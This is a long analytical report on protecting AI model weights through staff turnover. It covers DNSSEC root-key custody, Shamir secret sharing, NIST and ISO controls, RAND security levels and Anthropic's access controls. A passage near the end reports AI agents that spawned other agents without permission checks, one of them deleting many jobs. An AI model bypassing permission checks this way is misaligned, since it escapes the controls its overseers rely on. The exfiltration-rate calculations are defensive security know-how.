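| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 for each facility | 1 | A guard key, needed with an officer's key to open a deposit box |

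Using the root key takes at least seven people. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. One controller opens the safe with the module, and another opens the safe with the deposit boxes. Three crypto officers take out their cards and insert them into the module one at a time.

PTI chose these numbers to keep the chance of finding enough dishonest people in the right roles below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in those roles are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. If the administrator, the witness and the two controllers each have one colleague in the same role, the chance that all four places have at least one dishonest candidate is (1 − 0.95²)⁴, or about 0.009%. Multiplying the two gives about one in three million for one facility. This assumes that each person's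 honesty is independent of everyone else's, which may not hold. John Walker's spy ring, for example, grew because he recruited people he knew.

### Officers' cards and recovery shares

A crypto officer's card authorises a module to use the root key but contains no part of the key, so three stolen cards would be useless without a module.

PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key in its safes in case every module fails, and it has split the key that decrypts them into seven recovery shares. Any five share holders can rebuild that key to restore the root key to a new module. PTI cannot decrypt the backups without them, and they do not have the backups, so a thief would need five shares and a backup.

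When an officer leaves, PTI can end their access by changing a lock, because the officer's cards stay in PTI's safe and work only in its modules. If a former holder of a recovery share has copied it, PTI cannot end their access this way.

### When a holder resigns

The volunteers may not work for PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* requires those who resign to continue until PTI has found a successor and can induct the successor at a ceremony. Crypto officers may have to retire after five years, but PTI replaces at most one for this reason at each regular ceremony. Davies (2022), the head of IANA, said that many holders had served since 2010 and wished to move on, so IANA wanted to stagger the changes to retain knowledge.

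When a crypto officer is replaced, the ceremony administrator runs the handover and an internal witness attends in person. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives these steps:

1. The departing officer and the administrator open the deposit box with their two keys.
2. The departing officer and the successor check the contents.
3. PTI changes the lock. It can also give the successor a vacant box and change the old lock later.
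4. The administrator gives the successor two new keys, and the successor tests both.
5. The successor signs the audit log and the safe's log, and locks the box.

Changing the lock means PTI does not have to trust the departing officer to return every key. It also protects PTI if the officer refuses to cooperate, which matters because the officers are volunteers with no contractual duty to do the job. PTI can force open the box of an officer who has disappeared, check the contents and appoint someone else. When a safe security controller leaves, PTI changes the safe's combination.

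A recovery share holder can hand over the share at any convenient place. The departing holder brings the sealed bag, the administrator and a witness check its serial number, and the successor inspects it for tampering. The successor receives the same share, so the intact seal is the main evidence that the previous holder did not copy it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also requires share holders to prove each year that they still have the bag and the card, and to bring the card to a ceremony every five years for testing or updating.

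PTI publishes the scripts, logs and photographs of its ceremonies, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists every current and former holder with their years of service. By November 2026 the 21 posts had changed hands 19 times, 14 of them since the start of 2022, and another 12 volunteers were in reserve. An AI company might not want to publish the names of the people who guard its weights, but it could keep the same history in its custody record.

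### The death of a share holder

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher whose discoveries helped make the case for signing the root, held one of the seven recovery shares from 2010. He died in April 2021. Davies described the search for his share in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). PTI had no emergency contact for him. He had kept the share's location secret, as the job required, and his family did not know it either.

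After many months, his family and PTI worked out that the share was probably in a bank in New York, although his parents said he had been living in San Francisco. The family flew to New York and had his deposit box drilled open. The bag was inside, still sealed, and Davies took it to a safe at ICANN's offices, so ICANN itself temporarily held one of the shares meant for outsiders. PTI planned to appoint a successor at its ceremony on 12 May 2022, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022), and David Lawrence took over the post that year.

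PTI could have replaced the whole set of shares instead, but that requires all the share holders to attend, and the pandemic made this impractical. Its procedure now recommends that each holder name an emergency contact. If a share comes back without good evidence that nobody tampered with it, PTI should treat it as compromised.

Davies also questioned whether the recovery shares were worth having. The backups are in the same buildings as the modules, so a disaster that destroyed every module could well destroy the backups too. PTI had never needed the shares. He suggested storing the backups elsewhere or opening a third facility, but noted that a third facility would give attackers another target.

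### Splitting a secret into seven shares

The best-known way to split a secret is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola, while many parabolas pass through any two. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the curve.

To keep the numbers small, the following example works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Real systems use a vastly larger prime number. Suppose the secret is 5. The person splitting it picks two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and uses them in the formula

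*f*(*x*) = 5 + 2*x* + *x*² (mod 11).

Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. The seven shares are 8, 2, 9, 7, 7, 9 and 2. Some values repeat, which is harmless because the calculation also uses each holder's number.

Any three holders can recover *f*(0), which is the secret. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

3 × *f*(1) − 3 × *f*(2) + *f*(3) = 24 − 6 + 9 = 27,

and 27 leaves a remainder of 5. Other groups of three use different multipliers but get the same answer.

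Two holders learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. Holders 1 and 2, for example, get 18 plus holder 3's unknown share. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each gives a different secret, so all 11 secrets remain equally likely. For a quorum of 5 of 7, the formula would include powers up to *x*⁴.

### Refreshing the shares

A departing holder may keep a copy of their share. One copy is harmless by itself, but copies can accumulate. If two former holders kept copies of different shares, they would need only one dishonest current holder with a third share to reach a quorum of three. The three shares must all be different, because copies of the same share count as one.

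Share refreshing gives every holder a new share of the same secret. The organisation adds a second random formula to the first, one whose value at zero is 0, such as 5*x* + 5*x*². The shares become 7, 10, 3, 8, 3, 10 and 7. The first three new shares give 3 × 7 − 3 × 10 + 3 = −6, which is again 5 modulo 11.

Old and new shares can't be used together to recover the secret. Combining holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gives 3 × 8 − 3 × 10 + 3 = −3, or 8 modulo 11, which is not the secret. So a thief who steals one share before each refresh never collects a usable set.

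But if three different shares from the same old set survive, they still reveal the secret, because refreshing has not changed it. The old values 8, 2 and 9 still give 5. Refreshing therefore depends on holders destroying their old shares. Nobody can verify that a holder has not kept a hidden copy, and only replacing the secret removes that risk.

When PTI issues a new set of recovery shares, it also replaces the key that the shares rebuild. It would then have to destroy every backup that the old key can decrypt. Otherwise, anyone with five old shares and an old backup could still recover the root key.

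Replacing the root key itself would make even that combination useless for signing new answers. But replacement is slow because computers across the internet must first be updated to trust the new key, which is probably why PTI does not replace the root key whenever a volunteer leaves. PTI first replaced the root key in 2018. It generated the next key in 2024 and scheduled it to begin signing on 11 October 2026, according to an ICANN timeline on NOG.fi.

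### When holders are absent

Suppose each of seven holders is unavailable 20% of the time, independently of the others. A quorum of three fails if none, one or two of them are available. The probability is

0.2⁷ + 7 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶ + 21 × 0.8² × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0047,

or about 0.5%. A sole custodian who is away just as often fails 20% of the time. The same method, with PTI's assumption that 5% of people are dishonest, allows a comparison of several arrangements:

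| Arrangement | Too few people available | Enough dishonest people to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sole custodian | 20% | 5% |
| Custodian and alternate, either of whom can act alone | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 7 | 15% | 0.0006% |

An alternate reduces the risk of absence but gives a thief two people to approach. A quorum of 3 of 7 handles both risks better than a sole custodian. A quorum of 5 of 7 protects much better against dishonesty, but would often be hard to assemble at short notice. That delay seems acceptable for a backup that PTI hardly expects to use, but not for a key it needs every quarter.

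Vacancies quickly make a quorum more likely to fail. A quorum of three fails 1.7% of the time with one post empty and 5.8% with two empty. A quorum of five fails 15% of the time with every post filled and 34% with one empty. This is a good reason to have approved replacements waiting.

However, absences are not always independent. These percentages did not hold during the pandemic, because travel restrictions affected many holders at once. PTI prepared to replace the root key in 2020 and again in 2021, but postponed the replacement both times. At an AI company, several holders from one team might leave together for a competitor or be laid off at the same time. Choosing holders from different teams and offices, and including a few outsiders, would reduce this risk.

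If too few crypto officers can attend, PTI postpones the ceremony, provided the existing signatures will last long enough. Otherwise, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), it can ask officers to send their keys by courier, or have its staff drill open the deposit boxes on camera. Because PTI can bypass the officers' locks in an emergency, the quorum protects the root key better against a few people acting in secret than against PTI acting openly as an organisation.

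### Quorums for encrypted weights

An AI company could encrypt an archived checkpoint and split the key among seven people, any three of whom could rebuild it. An engineer who left with one share and the encrypted files could not decrypt the files. When a holder left, the company could refresh the shares and give a new one to the successor.

If the company suspected that three old shares had survived, it could re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new key and delete the old version. This would be far easier than replacing the internet's root key, because nobody outside the company would have to change anything. But the old key would still decrypt any old copy that had already left the company.

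The quorum cannot protect weights that a running server has already decrypted. The root key stays inside a module even while PTI is using it, but an administrator with enough control of a server might copy a model's weights from the server's memory without holding a share. A company also could not practically gather three people every time a server restarted, so it would probably let software fetch the key automatically. Anyone able to give that software instructions could then bypass the quorum.

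A quorum is therefore best for copies that the company rarely opens, such as backups and old checkpoints. Even there, staff turnover would create more work than it does for PTI, whose volunteers often serve for more than a decade. If holders at an AI company stayed for three years on average, a group of seven would need a new member about every five months.

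## Security standards for leavers and movers

A quorum suits backups and old checkpoints, but staff reach most working copies of a model through ordinary accounts, groups and keys. General security standards have rules for removing this access when someone leaves or changes jobs. Some of the most detailed are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies follow it, as do cloud companies that want approval to sell to them through the government's FedRAMP programme. An AI company does not have to apply the catalogue to its own weights unless a contract or law requires it.

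Four of the controls deal with turnover. AC-2 covers accounts, PS-4 covers people who leave, PS-5 covers people who move within the organisation, and PS-7 covers outside staff such as contractors. FedRAMP includes all four in each of its three classes of requirements, B, C and D (the strictest). The current release of the catalogue, 5.2.0, dates from August 2025, and FedRAMP called it a minor update.

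### The four controls

AC-2, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, requires an organisation to appoint account managers and specify who may use each system and with what privileges. The organisation must notify the account managers, and anyone else it has chosen, when an account is no longer needed, when a user leaves or transfers, and when a person's need for the information changes. A change in need can come weeks before a departure, and the account managers should hear about it then, because the person already has access they no longer need. The personnel office probably won't know that the work has finished, so the person's manager has to report it.

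AC-2 also requires a process for changing shared passwords and keys when someone leaves the group that uses them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that this keeps former members out of the shared account. The process matters most for accounts of last resort, which administrators keep for when the network is down. NIST exempts these accounts from automatic disabling, so a leaver who remembers the password could still use one unless somebody changes it.

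PS-4 applies when someone's employment ends. According to FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, the organisation must:

- disable the person's access within a period it has set;
- revoke the passwords, keys and other credentials associated with that person;
- hold an exit interview that covers security;
- recover security-related property, such as access tokens and building passes;
- keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled.

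The last duty is the closest thing to a handover in the four controls. It would keep a company from losing a set of weights if only the leaver had the key. But PS-4 does not require the organisation to name a successor, let alone require the successor to count the copies.

An optional addition to PS-4 has leavers sign an acknowledgement of their continuing legal duties. This is weaker than a leaving certificate because the leaver does not state that they have returned or deleted anything. FedRAMP does not include the addition in any of its three classes. NIST accepts that an exit interview may be impossible if, for example, the person stops coming to work. It also suggests that organisations sometimes disable an account before telling its user that they are being dismissed.

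PS-5 applies to movers. The organisation must confirm whether they still need their current access, change it where necessary and notify the people it has designated to be told. It must also start its chosen transfer actions within a set period, but the control has no deadline for finishing them. A company could open a request to remove a mover's old access on the first day, complete it six months later and still meet the deadline for starting.

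The transfer control, PS-5, has other gaps. NIST applies it to moves that are permanent or long enough to justify the work, so it may not cover an engineer lent to another team for three weeks. PS-4 requires the organisation to revoke a leaver's credentials, whereas PS-5 mentions only access authorisations. NIST does list returning old keys and closing old accounts among the actions a transfer may need, but the list also includes arranging access to records from the old job, which gives a team a legitimate reason to leave some access in place.

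Under PS-7, an outside provider must notify the organisation when staff who hold the organisation's credentials, badges or system privileges leave or transfer, and the organisation must check that the provider does so. NIST tells organisations to put these requirements in their purchasing documents. An AI developer could use them to learn when an engineer at its cloud company resigns, which it would otherwise never hear about. But the contract would have to state clearly that it also covers people who can reach the weights through the cloud company's own accounts. The pathogen rules' definition of access, which includes anyone able to gain possession, would work well for this.

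PS-4 does not require a company to notify anyone. According to Open Security Architecture, a site that tracks the controls, NIST removed the notification clause from PS-4 in Revision 5 of the catalogue. It added notice periods to AC-2 instead, along with a requirement to align account management with the processes for leavers and transfers. A company that assigns the personnel controls to its personnel office and the access controls to its engineers should therefore check that someone is responsible for the notices.

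### Deadlines the organisation sets itself

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own deadlines. FedRAMP has previously set some of them for cloud companies. Cloudaware's *AC-2 Account Management (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the FedRAMP control, gives eight hours to notify account managers that a user has left, transferred or no longer needs the information, and 24 hours to notify them that an account is no longer needed. It also requires a review of privileged accounts every quarter and of other accounts every year. FedRAMP's current pages assign no values to these controls, so cloud companies apparently choose their own. The FBI's rules for criminal justice data allow one day to report that a user has left or transferred, according to a copy on myctrl.tools.

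These deadlines are for giving notice, and access may stay open for longer. A rule at Tarleton State University in Texas requires staff to disable a leaver's account as soon as they receive notice. If a manager reports a departure five days late and the technical staff close the account in ten minutes, the technical staff have followed the rule, but the account has stayed open five days too long. A better standard would count from when the person stops needing access and set separate limits for notice and removal.

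For weights, a company can work out what a deadline allows a thief to copy. At a transfer rate *r*, over a time *t*, the share of a model of size *S* that could leave is

share copied = *rt* / *S*.

In eight hours, a thief could transfer 3.6 terabytes at one gigabit per second, or nearly two copies of a two-terabyte model. An egress limit of ten megabits per second would reduce that to 36 gigabytes, which is less than 2% of the model, or about 7% if the thief has first shrunk it to a quarter of its size. An eight-hour deadline for revoking access can therefore be reasonable if egress is strictly limited, but is nearly useless otherwise.

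Some departures need a faster response. An addition to AC-2, which FedRAMP includes in classes C and D, requires the organisation to disable a person's account within a set time of discovering a significant risk. If Google had classed Linwei Ding's December upload as a significant risk, a fixed deadline would have forced it to decide sooner than it did.

FedRAMP also wants cloud companies to rely less on people notifying each other. Its *Identity and Access Management* (2026) includes an indicator under which automation manages the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts. NIST's reason for automating the handling of departures is that in a large organisation, some people who need to know about a departure are told too late or not at all. Automation still needs a recorded event to trigger it. The personnel system will usually record a resignation, but it may have no entry for an engineer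 who stops working on a model and stays at the company.

### What an assessor examines

NIST has a separate guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, under which they examine documents, interview staff and test systems. The web page *PS* reproduces its procedure for assessing the automated handling of departures. Assessors can examine the policy, departure records, the system's settings and the automatic notices it sent. They can also interview the staff responsible for personnel and information security, and test the process itself. NIST lets assessors tailor its procedures, so two assessments of the same company may differ a good deal in depth.

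According to myctrl.tools' *Account Management g.02*, one assessment objective in the guide for contractors that hold sensitive government information covers only whether the right people were notified of a departure or transfer in time. An unofficial checklist on the same site also calls for a year of notification records and evidence that the organisation revoked access within the required time.

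A notice or a closed ticket doesn't confirm that access has ended, because it shows only that somebody sent a message or reported doing the work. An account marked "disabled" may still open files, as Apple says happened with its network storage. The best evidence is a failed attempt to sign in with the old credential after the deadline. An assessor could ask to see this attempt on every storage system that holds a copy of the weights, since an account can be blocked on one system and still work on another.

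The Missouri Office of Administration tells state agencies to look periodically for inactive and orphaned accounts, both in individual applications and across whole systems. It allows the agency's own technical staff, its internal auditors or outside auditors to do the reviews. Technical staff know best where accounts are likely to be overlooked, but if they were supposed to close those accounts, they are checking their own work. An AI company could have its technical staff produce the lists and someone else compare them with the personnel records.

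Assessors should also look at what happens after a notice arrives. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, notifies its insider threat team of departing staff, according to GSA's *Termination and Transfer* (2022). Such a notice could prompt the team to search the person's past activity, the kind of search that eventually uncovered Ding's earlier uploads at Google.

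### Owners and returned assets under ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify companies against it. Its 2022 edition calls for an inventory of information and related assets that names an owner for each, a role close to that of a custodian. If the inventory lists every set of weights, it will show which ones need a new owner when someone leaves. NIST's four turnover controls require account managers but no owner for each asset, so a company that follows them could know who manages the storage accounts without knowing who is responsible for a particular checkpoint.

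ISO 27001 also requires people to return the organisation's assets when their employment or contract ends or changes. Open Security Architecture's *PS-05 Personnel Transfer* maps NIST's transfer control to this rule and to another on duties that continue after a job ends or changes. The ISO rule is better for movers than NIST's PS-4, which requires property to be recovered only from leavers.

The duty to return assets protects weights less well than laptops and badges, because a leaver can keep a copy. Companies choose which systems their ISO 27001 certification covers, and they can leave out controls if they justify doing so. A developer could therefore hold a certificate that covers its customer service but not its training cluster.

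### Proposals for AI laboratories

NIST and ISO address turnover expressly, while the main proposals for protecting frontier models do so mostly by implication. The best known is RAND's scale of five security levels, which ranks systems by the attackers they should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional attackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
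- SL4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as a strong state's intelligence service.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

Security level 3 (SL3) covers insiders acting alone, so a company that reaches it should be able to stop most leavers who try to take weights. Stopping an insider who works for a foreign state would require a higher level. The definitions don't set deadlines for revoking access or rules for handover, so a company that claims SL3 should be able to explain what it does when people leave.

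Several of RAND's measures would still make turnover easier to manage. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and running insider threat programmes. With fewer systems, the company has fewer access routes to close when an employee leaves. RAND places copy-resistant interfaces at SL3. SL4 includes enforcing egress limits in hardware and allowing only approved programs to run, which could stop a forgotten, unapproved script.

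RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialized in insider threats. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and others may well have known about insiders too. But the balance of expertise could help explain why the levels focus on attackers and their abilities. RAND also cautioned that the experts sometimes disagreed and did not all support every recommendation.

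Estimates of companies' security levels come from outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, and neither shows how quickly a particular company removes a mover's access.

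Plans for SL5 focus more on whom to admit than on what to do when they leave. Thiergart's task force of about 40 members wants US laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028. She argued that government security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much. If vetting takes months, a company that loses a custodian may have nobody cleared to take over, and a manager may be tempted to leave the old custodian's access in place. Separation would limit what movers accumulate, but staff would need new permissions each time they changed teams.

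*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies keep an inventory of the models they use internally and give the riskiest ones stronger protection. Its examples of risky models are versions without safety guardrails, models trained to misbehave for research, and versions with enhanced skills in fields such as cybersecurity. Some of these may never go through the tests that a public release would trigger. The inventory could later include training data and algorithms. A company could use it to set deadlines for removing access based on each model's risk. For example, it could remove access to a model without guardrails as soon as an employee changes roles, and allow a day for an ordinary model.

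A handover inventory needs a separate entry for each copy of the weights. According to the essay, Anthropic's public inventory groups models under names such as Claude Opus 4.6, so derivatives seem to fall under the parent model. A successor could not use such an inventory to count checkpoints, though it may be enough for outsiders who want to understand the risks.

The essay also urges companies to ask staff how stricter security would affect their work. This could matter for turnover, because some staff may resign if they find the controls intolerable.

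The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, has no specific rule for leavers or movers in its advice on basic security. Its *Issue Brief* recommends least privilege for people and software, and accurate, up-to-date records of employees' credentials, permissions and access. To keep such records, a company would have to update them when people leave. The Forum also advises companies to label sensitive information, avoid long-lasting credentials, and require at least two administrators for critical tasks. This last recommendation goes further than FedRAMP, which does not include NIST's control for two-party approval in any of its three classes.

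The Forum suggests that companies use ISO 27001 where it applies, which indirectly brings some explicit rules on turnover into its advice. It also recommends independent audits even where nobody requires them. But the Forum presents its advice as a starting point that may not suit every firm, so an outsider cannot assume that its members follow all of it.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts about what the field should do next. None of the ten priorities they rated most important is specifically about departures. The third is a way to limit and audit what AI agents may do, and the seventh is a set of methods for auditing the security of AI companies. Personnel vetting appears among the wider priorities. Some of the researchers work for a firm that sells security assessments, and one co-founded a company that makes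 tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed these interests, and independent reviewers looked specifically for bias.

### An engineer changes teams

Suppose an engineer moves from model training to a product team at 9 a.m. on a Monday. She can read checkpoints through her membership of the training group, and she approves other people's requests for weights. She also has a long-lived key, a laptop, and several AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, running under her account. Her employer allows eight hours for notices and, for most items, 24 hours for removal. It could plan the move like this:

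| Item | Owner | Whom to notify | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint access | Custodian of the checkpoints | Manager of the storage accounts | 24 hours | Group membership log and a refused test read |
| Approver role | Head of training | Security officer and the other approvers | At the move, with a replacement already in post | Record of the change and a refused test approval |
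| Long-lived key | Training engineer who takes over the script that uses it | Administrator of the key system | 24 hours | List of all keys she created and a refused attempt with the old one |
| Laptop | Manager of the company's devices | Her new manager | Two working days | Serial number, record of a search for weights, and record of the wipe |
| AI agents | Training engineer who takes over their tasks | Administrator of the agent system and both teams | 24 hours | Lists of running agents and their credentials, before and after |

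The training group removes her after 25 hours, which is one hour late. The approver role, the laptop and the agents are all dealt with on time. But nobody has listed the key, which she created two years earlier for a script that backs up checkpoints every night. A review finds it on day 60, and the company disables it the same day. Her exposure window is

max(25 hours, …, 60 days) = 60 days.

If the company measured only how fast it changed group membership, it would record a window of 25 hours and a minor breach of its deadline. With an egress limit of ten megabits per second, someone could copy under 6% of a two-terabyte model in 25 hours, but all of it three times in sixty days. The late removal from the group is a small problem, and the company should focus on finding out how the key was left off the list.

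Automatic clean-up might not have caught the key. Another addition to AC-2 requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, break policy or have been inactive for a set period. Her key has no expiry date, belongs to a current employee and is used every night. It breaks policy, but only someone who knows she has changed jobs could tell. The Forum's advice to avoid long-lasting credentials would have worked better. If keys expired after seven days unless the training team renewed them, hers would have stopped working within a week, as long as renewal was not automatic.

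Disabling the key too early would stop the nightly backups, so someone first has to take over the script and give it a new key. This is a common reason teams delay revoking keys. The new owner can test the script with the new key on the Monday morning and disable the old one that afternoon.

Any agent she started for the training team can also keep working under her name, because her account stays open while she works for the company. The agent may also gain the rights she receives for the product job, and could then combine access that no single job is meant to have. The storage log would show her name for every file an agent read, making it hard to tell her activity from an agent's.

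A company can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own account, with a named owner, limited rights and an end date. NIST's account types already include service accounts, so AC-2 can apply to agents without new wording. When the owner moves, the company either stops the agent or transfers it to the successor with new credentials. When someone leaves, closing the main account may not be enough, because an agent may have obtained a separate key that still works.

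An employee's laptop may hold cached credentials or a copy of a checkpoint. A mover usually keeps the same laptop, so nobody thinks to inspect it. Wiping it takes perhaps half a day of the mover's time, which seems reasonable for someone who has handled weights but excessive for most movers.

### Checking every leaver

Auditors often examine a sample of records. Suppose 200 people left a company last year and ten of them still have access. An auditor who checks 25 leavers at random will on average find 1.25 of the ten. The auditor finds none if all ten fall among the 175 people outside the sample, which has a probability of

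(175/200) × (174/199) × … × (166/191) ≈ 0.25.

An auditor would therefore find no problem in about one audit in four at a company where ten leavers, or 5%, had kept their access. With the same sample size, the auditor would miss all such leavers 51% of the time if there were five, and 87.5% of the time if there were only one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check 51 leavers if ten had kept their access, and 190 if only one had.

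A sample can still be a sensible way to check whether a process generally works. If three of the 25 leavers have kept access, the company knows it has a serious problem and can look further. But if the auditor finds one leaver with access and the company closes that account, others are probably still open. A single person is enough to take a model, so for weights the company needs to know whether each leaver still has access.

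Full reconciliation means comparing the complete list of leavers with the complete lists of accounts, keys and other access. Software can match 200 names in seconds, so there is little reason to check only a sample once the lists exist. Getting the lists is harder, particularly from systems that a single team runs for itself. Someone also has to investigate accounts that don't match anyone's name, such as "backup2".

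A safer method is to start from the access and ask, for every working account, key and agent, which current employee needs it and for what job. Anything without an answer is suspect, including keys that a check against the list of leavers would miss. This method also finds access kept by movers, whose names are still on the staff list. The engineer's backup key would have failed the check on the first day, because she was no longer in a job that needed it. A company could run the check every night and have staff review only the exceptions.

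Even this method covers only the access the company knows about. It would miss a storage system that nobody had put on the list, or a software flaw that keeps a closed account working. To help find these gaps, security staff can pick some recent leavers and try all their old credentials on the systems themselves. These tests check whether the records used in the reconciliation match the access those leavers actually have.

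### How often former staff keep access

Reliable public figures on how many leavers still have working access seem to be scarce, so the 5% in the audit example is illustrative. The dispute between Apple and OpenAI does not provide a rate either, because OpenAI had an interest in making Apple's failure look ordinary, and Apple's statement about other affected users concerned a single flaw.

To measure what share of leavers keep access and for how long, a company could take everyone who left in a year, list the access each person had on their last day, and test all of it after one day, one week and one month. Movers would need a separate count, based on what their new jobs required.

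Surveys are easier but less reliable. Former employees may not know that an old key still works, and those who have used one have good reason not to admit it. Managers can report only the cases they have found, so a company that never looks may report none. Figures from a company's own tests would be better, but companies with embarrassing results are probably the least likely to publish them.

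## Anthropic: two-party approval and its limits

Anthropic has published more than most AI companies about how it protects its weights, but it has not published how quickly it removes departing employees' access to them. In May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the ASL-3 security measures should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

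Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet this standard, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists ten notable ones. The company also holds an ISO 27001 certificate and draws on NIST's SP 800-53. It therefore presumably has the procedures those standards call for when staff leave or change roles, though it does not describe them publicly.

### Ten controls across a departure

The grouping below, which is not Anthropic's, places each of the ten controls in the period of a departure when it is most useful. Most of the controls also help at other times.

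| Period | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before notice | Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Before notice | Egress limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive networks |
| Before notice | Cloud storage restrictions | Block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter |
| Before notice | Approved software | Lets employees' devices run only programs the company has approved |
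| Before notice | Network segmentation | Separates environments, so access to one does not open the others |
| Notice to last day | Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity |
| After the last day | Hardware security keys | Require a physical key to sign in |
| After the last day | Device authorisation | Admits only approved company devices to systems containing weights |
| After the last day | Hourly re-authentication | Makes users of privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour |
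| After the last day | Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from outside approved locations, even with valid credentials |

The last four controls would have made it harder to do what Apple accuses Chang Liu of doing. Device authorisation would have blocked his old laptop if Apple had taken it off the approved list. Hourly re-authentication would have cut off a program that stayed signed in, as long as his account had been closed in the sign-in system. Network source policies seem the best safeguard for a company that forgets to revoke a leaver's access, because they block requests from the leaver's home even if the account still works. They would not stop a leaver who borrows a colleague's computer inside the network, as Apple says Liu did.

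A list of approved software mainly stops malware. Apple alleges that Tang Tan copied his work Mac with Migration Assistant, which comes with the operating system and so might well have been on such a list.

Monitoring helps after a resignation only if the logs cover what the leaver did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in its logging, according to a security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company found out. If the employee had resigned that week, the AI monitoring records would not have shown this activity, though other logs might have.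 The monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

### How two-party approval works

Anthropic discussed two-party approval as early as July 2023, in Anthropic's *Frontier model security*. Its plans of October 2024 went further and aimed to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights altogether, as the Anthropic page on its Responsible Scaling Policy records. By May 2025 the system worked like this:

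1. An employee who needs access to weights signs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee writes a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request when the employee makes it.
4. The permission lasts for a limited period and then ends automatically.

The fourth step makes revocation much easier. Suppose permissions last eight hours, and an engineer makes her final request at 4 p.m. on her last day. Her access ends at midnight even if no one remembers to revoke it. When someone changes teams, their old access expires the same way.

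As far as Anthropic's description shows, the right to request access does not end automatically, so the company still has to remove people who leave or change roles from the lists of requesters and approvers. If it forgets, a former engineer would still need an approved device, a working account and a current employee willing to approve the request, which makes the risk much smaller than that of a forgotten storage key.

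The value of the second person depends partly on who may approve. Sella Nevo's example had 50 employees who each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, which gave a 64% chance of a leak. If any of the 50 can approve any other's request, a theft takes two dishonest people. The chance that the group contains at least two is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.26.

If only a separate team of five can approve requests, and its members are equally honest, a theft needs a dishonest person in each group. The chance of that is

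(1 − 0.98⁵⁰) × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.06.

A separate team therefore seems well worth having, but Anthropic does not say who its approvers are. Both calculations assume that people act independently, which is doubtful when several colleagues are leaving together for the same start-up. They also leave out honest approvers who click "yes" without reading the justification, which is probably the more common failure.

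Even a careful approver checks only the reason for a request, not what happens afterwards, and an engineer whose job is to move checkpoints will often have a good reason. Anthropic describes the benefit of two-party approval mainly as protection against stolen accounts, since an outsider who takes over one employee's account still can't reach the weights alone. It also said in 2025 that it was working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. When an employee leaves, the company also has to close any exceptions made for that person.

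### What an egress limit can do

Once someone has access, an egress limit determines how long it takes to copy the weights over the network. Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte" but publishes neither their exact size nor its limit. For a model of *S* bytes and a limit of *r* bits per second,

time to copy = 8*S* / *r*.

A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. The second column of times assumes that the thief has first shrunk the model to a quarter of its size:

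| Egress limit | Full model | Shrunken model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At 100 megabits per second, someone who started copying the model at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have all of it by Sunday afternoon. The same transfer would take more than two weeks at 10 megabits per second, which would give security staff more time to notice it.

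The calculation is less reassuring when an employee starts copying long before resigning. Linwei Ding began copying files 584 days before he left his job at Google. Copying a two-terabyte model over the same period would require an average of only 0.32 megabits per second, about a thirtieth of the ten-megabit limit. The limit would not affect this transfer, so the company would need another way to recognise it as suspicious.

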